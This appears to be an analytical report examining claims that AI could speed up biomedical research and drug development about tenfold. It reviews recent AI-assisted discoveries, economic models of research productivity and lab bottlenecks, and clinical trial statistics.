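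If all 950 agents worked throughout, they put in 19,950 hours, or about ten working years. At $22.50 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's demonstration in April, that would cost about $450,000, although the two jobs may have used very different amounts of computing. A scientist who took three months would put in about 500 hours. In this case, the large team finished sooner but used far more working hours, which is worthwhile only if somebody needs the answer quickly or the agents become much cheaper.

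Human scientists performed all the laboratory work, according to Anthropic's post as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The scientists have not established what the enzymes do. Amodei wrote on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own release. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, also found the results interesting but pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic had not published the results in a peer-reviewed journal.

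A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings either. They had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre said they had shared key results with it in the process. He fears that Anthropic used this material to train later models. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists have no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

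The overlap seems close. Anthropic regards Claude's main contribution as identifying the RNA molecules and protein that accompany the enzyme, and Mestre says his group identified them more than a year earlier. He also says both teams relied on data from the same 2022 experiment, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian report on the dispute.

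If Mestre's account is accurate, the Copenhagen group found the enzymes first, but Claude may still have reached the result independently. That would be good evidence of its ability, perhaps better than the Imperial test, because Anthropic's broad request to search for interesting enzymes did not point towards a particular answer. But if Mestre's drafts were in the training data, the search would show little more than Claude's ability to recall them. Anthropic denies that they were, and outsiders cannot inspect the data to check. They also cannot judge how specific Anthropic's instructions were, because the company has not published its exact prompts.

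Mestre's claim does help Anthropic in one respect. If two groups found the same system separately, it is less likely to be a mistake.

### Research without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to avoid leaked answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two projects. The researchers who had originally worked on each question examined the results and rejected both. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

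Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may judge work that competes with their own harshly. Still, machine learning should suit AI agents unusually well, because they can run experiments on a computer, get results within hours and try again, without having to keep cells alive. If agents can do all the engineering in machine learning and still not convince specialists, it would be surprising if they could run an open-ended biology project by themselves. The models were also much newer than the ones in the Nature papers, so their age does not explain the failure.

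Another difficulty in biology is that somebody must do the experiments. Amodei expects powerful AI to direct them partly by telling people what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how well that works. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

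Those percentages amount to about nine people in all, so the trial could have detected only a very large benefit on that measure. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not significantly. These results are compatible with modest help from AI, and newer models may help more. Trained technicians may also benefit more from written advice than novices do, because they already know how to handle a pipette and what healthy cells look like. But the trial is evidence against the idea that good instructions can quickly make anyone competent at lab work, so a company with a million AI biologists could not staff its laboratories with untrained people.

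### A test for the next announcement

Readers can judge a reported AI discovery by asking whether it is new or rediscovered, whether anyone has tested it, and whether an independent group has repeated it. Here are the answers for the main biomedical results above.

| Result | New? | Tested? | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs | New use proposed for existing drugs | In cell lines | Rests on one team's work |
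| Liver fibrosis drugs | New use proposed for existing drugs | In human organoids | Several batches, one team |
| Gene transfer in bacteria | Rediscovered, by design | Yes, by people beforehand | The human work is an independent check |
| Ripasudil for the eye | Reported as a new use | In human retinal cells | Analysts rechecked the data, not the experiment |
| Protein binders | New molecules | For binding only | Two outside laboratories took the measurements |
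| CRISPR-like enzymes | Disputed | Function still unknown | Perhaps, by unpublished work in Copenhagen |

"Tested" needs the closest reading of the three, because it can mean anything from a computer simulation to a trial in thousands of patients. None of the results in the table had reached patients. It also helps to know how many ideas failed, because three successes are informative out of five but not out of an unknown number. Rediscovering a known result can be excellent evidence that an AI system reasons well, but it gives patients nothing they would not have had anyway.

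### How close this is to a human-level researcher

Voss's argument starts with a single AI as good as a cancer researcher with a PhD. By late 2026 AI systems could match or beat skilled people at several parts of that job, such as surveying a large literature, designing proteins and interpreting instrument data. But in the biomedical projects described here, people set the goal and did the laboratory work. In the leukaemia and eye studies, they also chose which of the AI's ideas to test. An AGI would have to make most of those choices well on its own. The preprint on Biomni, another AI agent for biomedical research, says that "no system yet captures the full scope of human biomedical expertise".

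The evidence also lags behind the technology because peer review takes time. The best-documented results, from Co-Scientist and Robin, came from models that were far out of date when the papers appeared. The most striking claims are about the newest models, but most of these rest on the developer's own account. The limits of Gemini 2.0 shouldn't be taken as the limits of AI in late 2026, but an unreviewed announcement doesn't prove that newer models have overcome them.

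In July, Amodei gave STAT three reasons why the tenfold speed-up had not happened, according to IBTimes UK, and these experiments fit them. The rejected machine-learning projects suggest that the models still fall short. Robin needed specialists to word its instructions, and the biomedical ideas all depended on a laboratory. A better model would remove the first limit and perhaps ease the second, but the need for a laboratory would remain.

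## How much faster research would go with many more researchers

A hundred times as many researchers would probably not make research a hundred times as fast. Some would repeat one another's work, and others would have to wait for experiments to finish. The easiest problems would also run out sooner. Simple models of these effects can estimate a speed-up factor from the number of AI researchers. This factor is the time a piece of work takes now divided by the time it would take with AI. However, nobody has good measurements of the models' inputs for biology.

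### Duplicated effort

Economists often describe progress with an idea production function. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this one:

growth rate of technology = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers, A is the level that technology has reached, and α is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles, because people working in parallel duplicate some effort. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

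Leaving β aside for now, a tenfold speed-up needs 10^(1/λ) times as many researchers:

| λ | Researchers needed for a tenfold speed-up | Speed-up from 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 0.75 | 22 times | 32 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 3.2 |

The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. Adding the 50 million geniuses Amodei imagines would multiply that workforce by about 100. This would give almost exactly his tenfold speed-up at λ = 0.5, but only a 3.2-fold speed-up at λ = 0.25. Even if all 900,000 AI researchers in the earlier example worked on biology, they would multiply the workforce by only 2.8, giving a 1.7-fold speed-up at λ = 0.5. Counting biologists in the rest of the world would make all these speed-ups smaller.

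*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 for the economy as a whole. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.5 in an example about AI research, so four times the computing power doubles the speed. Neither figure is a measurement for biology. Copies of one model might have a lower λ than human scientists because they tend to think of the same experiments. But they can read a shared record of everything the others have tried, which scientists in rival laboratories can't.

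Even the shape of the equation is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions an alternative in which progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from one million researchers to 100 million would then speed up progress by a third.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which divides the growth of the US economy's productivity by the effective number of researchers and calls the result research productivity. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the US has to double its research effort that often to maintain its rate of growth.

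In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell to a fifth of its 1970 level. It had fallen to an eleventh by 2007, then partly recovered. Nine times the effort therefore brought only 1.8 times as many new drugs a year. If the same relation held, ten times as many new drugs a year would take roughly 5,000 times the effort. This extrapolation is crude because it treats the whole fall in drugs per unit of effort as a result of adding researchers, including any part caused by changes in approval rules. Counting drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge.

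They therefore also looked at years of life saved, and measured research effort by the number of scientific publications on a disease. For heart disease, publications about clinical trials rose 24-fold between 1968 and 2011 while the years of life saved per publication fell 25-fold, so the much larger research effort saved years of life at about the same rate as before.

The results for cancer are less clear. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity fell 4.8-fold if we count only clinical trials as research, but just 1.2-fold if we count all publications. The decline came after a rise that lasted until the mid-1980s. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later, so we can still hope that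 a new technique could make a field easy again for a while.

Harder ideas matter a great deal for the compressed 21st century, because a tenfold speed-up on the first day may not last. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 and growth at about 1.5% a year. Suppose that AI researchers multiply the pace of progress by ten overnight and that their number then stays the same. If A starts at 1, then after t years

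A^β = 1 + β × 0.015 × 10 × t.

After ten years A^β is 6.1, so A, the level of technology, is 1.70. Reaching that level at 1.5% a year would have taken about 36 years. About 25 years' worth of that progress would come in the first five years, and by the end of the ten years research would be going only 1.6 times as fast as before AI. These figures are for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine, where progress tends to add a steady number of years to life expectancy instead of a steady percentage.

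Progress would be much faster if the number of AI researchers kept growing. Using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* finds that a decade could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress. It assumes fivefold growth in effective researchers. This must mean fivefold every year, because a single fivefold rise would make progress only 3.3 times as fast. Ten years of this growth would multiply the workforce almost ten million times, which would require an extraordinary expansion of computing, AI models that become far cheaper to run, or both.

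### Steps that keep their old pace

The idea production function treats research as one activity, but a project has many steps, and AI may speed up only some of them. If AI makes a share p of the project's time s times faster, the speed-up factor for the whole project is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

The part of a project that AI cannot accelerate limits how much faster the whole project can go, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If 90% of a project's time goes to work that AI can do 100 times faster, the whole project goes 9.2 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the project would go only ten times faster. If AI can accelerate only half of the project, the limit is twice as fast.

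The formula shows why impressive results on one task can make little difference to a whole project. For example, Robin is said to save about 300 hours in planning experiments, which would be only 5% of a three-year project of about 6,000 working hours.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, used the same reasoning to estimate how fast biomedical research could go. They divided a project into nine tasks:

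1. gathering and combining what is already known
2. forming hypotheses
3. designing experiments
4. getting ethics approval and permits
5. carrying out the experiments
6. analysing the data
7. interpreting the results
8. writing the paper
9. getting it published

They classed the fifth task, carrying out the experiments, as physical and the other eight as cognitive. They searched the literature from the five years up to March 2025 and found 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications. Most were either less than threefold or very large, meaning more than tenfold for physical tasks and more than 50-fold for cognitive ones. From these they estimated that current AI could double the speed of both kinds of work, and that future AI might do physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster.

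The large speedups come from narrow tasks under good conditions. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes each, while human editors reported taking 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as one person doing two a day. But the robot worked around the clock and handled 16 samples at a time, so much of its advantage came from running many experiments at once, which a bigger human team could also do. In one protein-engineering project, automation reduced the time to six months, from between 6 and 12 months. The developers thought one or two weeks would be possible in the best case, but they had not achieved it.

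Hebenstreit and colleagues applied their estimates to a hypothetical three-year project, about the length of a typical PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, including three months of waiting for biological processes that can't be sped up. The last row of the table below shows the limiting case of their example.

| Scenario | Cognitive work (months) | Hands-on work (months) | Biological waiting (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
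|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| Both kinds of work twice as fast | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster, laboratory unchanged | 0.24 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster, hands-on work 25 times faster | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Both kinds of work instantaneous | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The tenfold speed-up depends heavily on the wait being only three months. If biology takes six of the 12 physical months, the same AI finishes in 6.5 months and the speed-up falls to 5.6.

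The estimated speed-up also depends on counting ethics approval and publication as cognitive work that AI can do 100 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and that peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Most of the time for approval and review is spent waiting for other people. If approval still takes 50 days and review still takes 17 weeks, the project takes about nine months and is only four times faster. Other scientists can often read a paper before it is reviewed, so the delay to the field may be shorter, but no one can start a study on patients before it is approved.

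Hebenstreit and colleagues also sent an online questionnaire to eight senior biomedical researchers, who each answered it about a project they had led and published in a major journal. These projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one, and cognitive work had taken up 73% of that time. All seven who answered about experiment design thought a 100-fold speed-up was too optimistic, as did seven of the eight for forming hypotheses. Seven of the eight also thought a 25-fold speed-up was too optimistic for carrying out experiments. They had fewer doubts about paperwork. Four of seven found a 100-fold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing papers and three of eight for publication.

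One of the eight researchers said that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had measured a treatment's effect after three months, an experiment that takes at least three months to run. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Most saw little problem in people having to set the direction of research.

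Eight people are too few to represent biomedical science. They know how long experiments take, so their doubts about laboratory work should be taken seriously, but they have less reason to know how well a future AI would form hypotheses.

The study's most important limitation is that Hebenstreit and colleagues chose to consider only faster versions of existing methods. They excluded new methods, such as replacing experiments with computer simulations or using AI to choose experiments better, so that fewer are needed. Their tenfold estimate is therefore not an upper limit on what AI could do. It also describes how long one project takes, and a field with many more researchers could run many more projects at once.

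### More researchers than laboratories

Running many projects at once would require many more cells, animals and machines. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. In Amodei's example, an air force gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes.

A standard formula describes how well researchers can make up for a shortage of laboratories. Let R be the number of researchers and L the amount of laboratory capacity, both relative to today, and give them equal weight:

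output = (½R^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

ε is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when researchers can more easily do without laboratory work. If laboratories stay the same and the number of researchers grows without limit, output approaches 2^(ε/(1 − ε)) for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.5, unlimited researchers can at most double output. At ε = 0.8 they can raise it 16-fold, though only slowly, since a hundred times as many researchers would raise it 5.3-fold and a million times as many 14-fold. From ε = 1 upwards there is no ceiling. If someone doubles the laboratories, the ceiling doubles too.

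*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a formula of this kind for AI research, with computing power for experiments in place of laboratories. Nobody has a reliable value of ε for biology, and it probably varies between problems. It may be high for designing protein binders, because better designs like those Anthropic reported need far fewer laboratory tests. It must be low for finding out what a drug does to people over ten years, because more thinking can't shorten the ten years.

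*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the tasks within AI research as complements in the same way, with an elasticity of 0.61. In its model, unlimited AI that can do half of the tasks raises research output about sixfold, and a tenfold rise needs AI that can do at least 59% of them. Amdahl's law would require 90%, which is higher because the law assumes that no amount of extra work on one step can make up for too little on another.

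### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei agrees that intelligence alone is not enough. He lists five things that could limit even a country of geniuses:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
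- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He thinks these factors would hold AI back most at the beginning. Later, AI might find ways around some of them, for example by developing methods to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now have to learn from live animals.

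He begins his argument for a tenfold speed-up by observing that the same few scientists often make the major discoveries, which he attributes to skill. But a first success also brings a scientist money, students and equipment, which make a second more likely, so resources may explain some of the pattern.

If it is mostly due to skill, that supports Amodei's claim about powerful AI but weakens Voss's claim about a million copies of a competent researcher. Tadepalli makes a similar point about AI research. He finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, yet models that simply count researchers imply this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for differences in capability by writing the effective amount of AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is how capable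 the AI is and K is how much of it there is. At γ = 2, doubling capability is worth as much as quadrupling the number of copies. How strongly research effort responds to more capable AI is the hardest of the model's three links to measure.

Amodei also argues that many discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR, could have come years earlier. This is good evidence that biologists overlook things, but a clue's value is easy to see once we know where it led. Bacteria have many other odd features that turned out to be useless for medicine, and someone would have had to investigate those too. He says other discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, came late because promising work lacked support. AI researchers could pursue unpopular ideas without worrying about their careers, but they would still need funding for experiments.

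He adds that successful projects were often small and scrappy, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. Judging this would require knowing how many scrappy projects failed. If thousands failed for each success, making ten times as many discoveries could require a great deal of laboratory space, even if each project is cheap.

Finally, Amodei thinks many and perhaps most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so teams could work on them in parallel. He estimates that hundreds are waiting to be made. If so, discoveries need not get harder to make soon, since ten a year for ten years would use up only a hundred. But working in parallel wouldn't relieve a shortage of laboratories, so his argument works only if AI gets much more out of each experiment or laboratory capacity grows greatly. He suggests AI could get more out of experiments by designing them better and learning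 more from each round.

Biological progress may also speed up less than major discoveries do. If major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, progress is 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years yield roughly 28 to 55 years of progress at today's pace. Getting 50 to 100 years requires the rest of biology to speed up as much as the discoveries. Amodei believes that it mostly would, because everything else follows from the major discoveries, but turning a discovery into a treatment involves the most waiting.

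A tenfold speedup is thus a reasonable guess if AI is better than the best scientists and laboratories expand along with it. The evidence for it is much weaker if either condition fails. Amodei himself doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

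### Whether AI beyond human level would help

Some readers of the essay thought it far too cautious. They pointed out that AI would not stop improving when it matched the best humans, so within a few years medicine might have systems much smarter than any scientist. Amodei had answered this in a footnote. He expects AI will probably help create better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will increasingly determine how fast science goes.

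Whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress is uncertain. Tadepalli simulated a world with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. His model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers run short of computing power for experiments, so the true chance may be lower.

In biology, the three-year project in the table would take 3.4 months instead of 3.6 if future AI did the cognitive work instantly rather than 100 times faster. Extra intelligence adds almost nothing as long as the three months of waiting remain. The critics can be right only if smarter AI shortens the waiting or makes it unnecessary, as they expect it to. They suggest that robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, and that nanotechnology might do more. Robots would certainly help with hands-on work, but they can't make mice mature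 faster.

### How to speed up the experiments

In his reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty writes that he thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. To study a gene, for example, biologists usually have to copy the DNA and put it into living cells, which can take up to a week. E. coli bacteria divide every 20 minutes at best, and human cells only about once a day. His proposals cover laboratory work on cells, not animal studies or clinical trials.

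One proposal is to use organisms that grow faster, such as Vibrio natriegens, a bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes. Biologists could also breed faster strains of E. coli or give it a smaller genome, which it could copy more quickly. Copying genes without living cells could save a day or two per experiment. These gains are useful but modest, since cutting two days from a week-long step makes it 1.4 times as fast, and none of these methods makes human cells divide sooner.

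Cheaper DNA could help more. Making one letter of DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and costs about $0.10 now, but the price has not fallen since 2020. A protein with 1,000 building blocks needs 3,000 letters, or about $300 worth of DNA. If the price fell another hundredfold, $300 would pay for the DNA for 100 such designs. That would greatly help research that uses AI to produce good designs almost for free.

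Laboratory work is harder to automate than it looks. McCarty gives an example from Sam Rodriques, who heads FutureHouse, the non-profit organisation that built Robin. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months tracing a project's repeated failures to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket into the cell cultures. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Rodriques expects people to remain closely involved in laboratory work until robots can notice such things.

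The proposal with the greatest potential is a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments on real cells. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out new methods of this kind. More than a hundred scientists are working on such models, but cells are still very hard to predict. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. Even when biologists move a gene from a plant into E. coli, they generally have to test whether the cell will make a working protein.

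Building a virtual cell will therefore take a great many real experiments, with instruments that can follow many molecules at once over time. McCarty thinks AI could speed up this work but that better laboratory methods have to come first. If he is right, a company with a million AI biologists should start by putting many of them on measurement, cheaper DNA and automation, even though none of these cures anyone directly.

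## Drug development from first idea to approved medicine

A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market and can cost billions of dollars, according to PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic* reports that nearly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Clinical development, the stage that involves testing in people, takes up most of the time. Its median length was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). An AI research team could therefore remove every delay in the laboratory without shortening the longest stage.

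Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that changes what the target does, and test the best candidates in cells and animals. In phase 1 trials, they give the drug to a small number of people, mainly to see whether it is safe. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in patients, and in phase 3 they have to prove the benefit in larger groups. Regulators then review the evidence, and the company has to make the drug reliably and in large quantities.

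The table below shows an illustrative 12-year path. The phase 3 pass rate and the overall success rate of about 10% match averages cited in Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). The other figures are round numbers that fit those two.

| Stage | Years | Share that pass | Drugs entering per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule and animal tests | 4 | – | – |
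| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 55% | 10 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 35% | 5.5 |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 58% | 1.9 |
| Review | 1 | 90% | 1.1 |

If AI did the first four years' work instantly, the path would take eight years instead of 12, making it only 1.5 times as fast. With IQVIA's figure of 10 years for clinical development, the same change would cut the total from 14 years to 10, making the path 1.4 times as fast. If discovery still took four years but trials and review together took one, the path would take five years instead of 12, making it 2.4 times as fast. The compressed 21st century therefore depends more on faster trials than on faster discovery.

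Even if each drug still took 12 years to develop, the industry could get ten times as many drugs approved each year with ten times as many good candidates and enough patients and money to test them.

### Before the first patient

AI has already shortened the early stages, if the drug companies' own figures are right. Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, at eight weeks each. It now needs about three rounds of four weeks, so the work takes about 12 weeks instead of 64. At Novartis, the average time from the start of a project to a candidate drug has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Sanofi's head of AI strategy for research expects AI to cut early discovery time across the company's programmes by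 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five.

Choosing the right target is harder, and it matters more. Novartis says AI helped it find five targets for kidney disease. Bayer used AI to go through 100 million patient records in a few days and pick the five diseases best suited to its gene-editing technology, according to Newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report. An AI research team that had read everything about a disease might choose even better targets. But developers usually don't learn whether a target was right until phase 2, so the team would wait years for feedback.

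AI can also predict which molecules are likely to be toxic, which spares some animals and some wasted months.

### Faster trials

In 2023 Novartis used AI to choose the sites for a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio. The choice took a two-hour meeting instead of the usual four to six weeks (Fick and Erman, 2026, *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions*). That saved about a month in a trial that lasts for years. GSK hopes to make all its trials 15% faster with AI and other digital tools, which would save about a year on the seven years of trials in the table.

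Sanofi says it gained at least a year on its asthma drug lunsekimig because an AI-enabled analysis let it skip a dose-selection study. Companies also use AI to draft and cross-check the thousands of pages that regulators require. AstraZeneca hopes an AI agent will eventually halve the time it takes to develop a manufacturing process, according to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI's 'measurable impact'*.

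These savings did not yet show in industry-wide figures for 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials took longer that year and that the gaps between successive trials grew by three months. Companies spend those gaps analysing data, raising money and planning the next trial. Much of this is office work, so AI could plausibly make the gaps much shorter.

### Fewer failures

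Raising the success rate in phase 2 may be worth more than any of these savings. If the pass rate in the table doubled from 35% to 70%, developers would need five drugs entering phase 1 for each approval instead of ten. Instant discovery would bring each drug four years sooner, but just as many would fail. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that moving from the median phase 2 success rate to the top quarter would save a company $383 million per approval.

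So far AI seems to have helped mainly in phase 1. *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way* (Hindustan Times) cites a study published in 2024, which found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in early trials, compared with 40% to 65% historically. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a newer analysis that verified AI's involvement in each programme. At small companies, 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1 in the latest three-year period, substantially more than at similar companies without AI. In phase 2 the AI-enabled programmes did no better than the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to judge. The sample was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

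If phase 1 success rose from 55% to 75% and nothing else changed, overall success would rise from 10% to about 14%. This would be a real gain, but we would expect this pattern if AI made better molecules without understanding diseases any better. Roland notes that most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew.

AI could also reduce failures by predicting side effects. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey, quoted by Rawat in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, says unintended effects on other parts of the body cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages. Today's models struggle to predict these effects. If future AI avoided all of them, and every rescued drug also worked, overall success in the example would rise from 10% to about 17%.

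### Why each new drug costs more

Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* tracks 20 of the drug companies that spend most on research. Their average cost of developing a drug reached $2.67 billion in 2025, about twice the $1.3 billion of 2013, and inflation explains only part of the rise. Estimates vary widely depending on what they include. IntuitionLabs' *What It Actually Costs to Bring a Drug to Market* (2026) cites a study for the US health department that put the direct cost of one drug at $173 million. Including failed drugs roughly tripled this to $516 million, and including the cost of tying up money for years raised it to $879 million, all in 2018 dollars.

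AI has not reversed the trend. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* suggests that AI is probably adding to the cost per drug. This may be temporary, since companies pay for AI tools now but won't know for years whether the resulting drugs work.

The trend is also much older than today's AI, with Bloom and colleagues' figures going back to 1970. Regulators may be asking for more evidence than they used to, and each new drug has to improve on good existing ones. Another explanation is that cells in a dish and laboratory animals are poor guides to human patients, so companies spend heavily on candidates that were never going to work.

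Suppose a laboratory model scores N drug candidates, and the scores have a correlation r with how well the drugs would work in people. If both are normally distributed, the top-scoring candidate will on average work r × m standard deviations better in people than a typical one, where m is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates m is about 2.5, and for a million it is about 4.9.

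- 100 candidates at r = 0.3: 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75
- a million candidates at r = 0.3: 0.3 × 4.9 = 1.5
- 100 candidates at r = 0.6: 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5

Doubling the accuracy of the laboratory model therefore helps about as much as screening 10,000 times as many candidates. If an AI research team used a bad mouse model, screening a million molecules instead of 100 would help surprisingly little.

Osteoporosis, the loss of bone that often follows menopause, has an unusually good animal model. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do and respond similarly to drugs. According to Teslo, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase 3, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases. One disease can't prove that better animal models make drugs more likely to succeed, but this is the result we would expect if they do.

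### Do trials take years because most drugs barely work?

Amodei grants that bureaucracy slows trials, but he blames much of the delay on the drugs' small benefits. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so developers need huge studies to distinguish its benefit from chance. He argues that much better drugs would need much less testing, and that a drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

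The statistics support the first part of this. In a trial that gives half the patients the drug and compares survival, the number of deaths needed is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln h)²

where h is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided test for a false positive, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real.

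| Reduction in death rate | Deaths needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,830 |
| 20% | about 630 |
| 50% | about 65 |

A trial needs about a tenth as many deaths to show a benefit from a drug that halves the death rate as from one that cuts it by 20%. The trial's length shrinks by less, because patients still have to join and the disease still has to run its course. Suppose half of untreated patients die within a year and the trial enrols 50 patients a month. A trial of the weaker drug would reach the 630 deaths it needs after about 27 months, with 1,360 patients. A trial of the stronger drug would reach the 65 it needs after about eight months, with 410 patients.

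For a slower disease, even an excellent drug needs a long trial. If only 2% of untreated patients die each year, a trial of a drug that halves the death rate could follow 1,450 patients for three years to see 65 deaths. A trial of a drug that cuts the rate by 20% would have to follow nearly 12,000 patients for the same time.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. This is partly unfair, since his argument also concerns the size of the benefit, which affects how long a trial takes. But she gives a good example in osteoporosis, where Phase 3 trials usually need 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years because broken bones are fairly rare even among people at high risk. These trials cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two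 candidates remain in late-stage development despite the high success rate.

Amodei's best example is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months, though the first authorisations were for emergency use. The vaccines worked very well, but infections were also so common that trials quickly collected enough cases to compare, and governments paid for doses before the results were in. A drug for a slow, uncommon disease would have neither advantage.

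### Waiting, rare harms and patients

The smaller a trial, the less researchers learn about a drug's safety. About 205 people would take the drug in the eight-month trial above. If none of them had a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about one patient in 70 (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number treated). Researchers would have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000.

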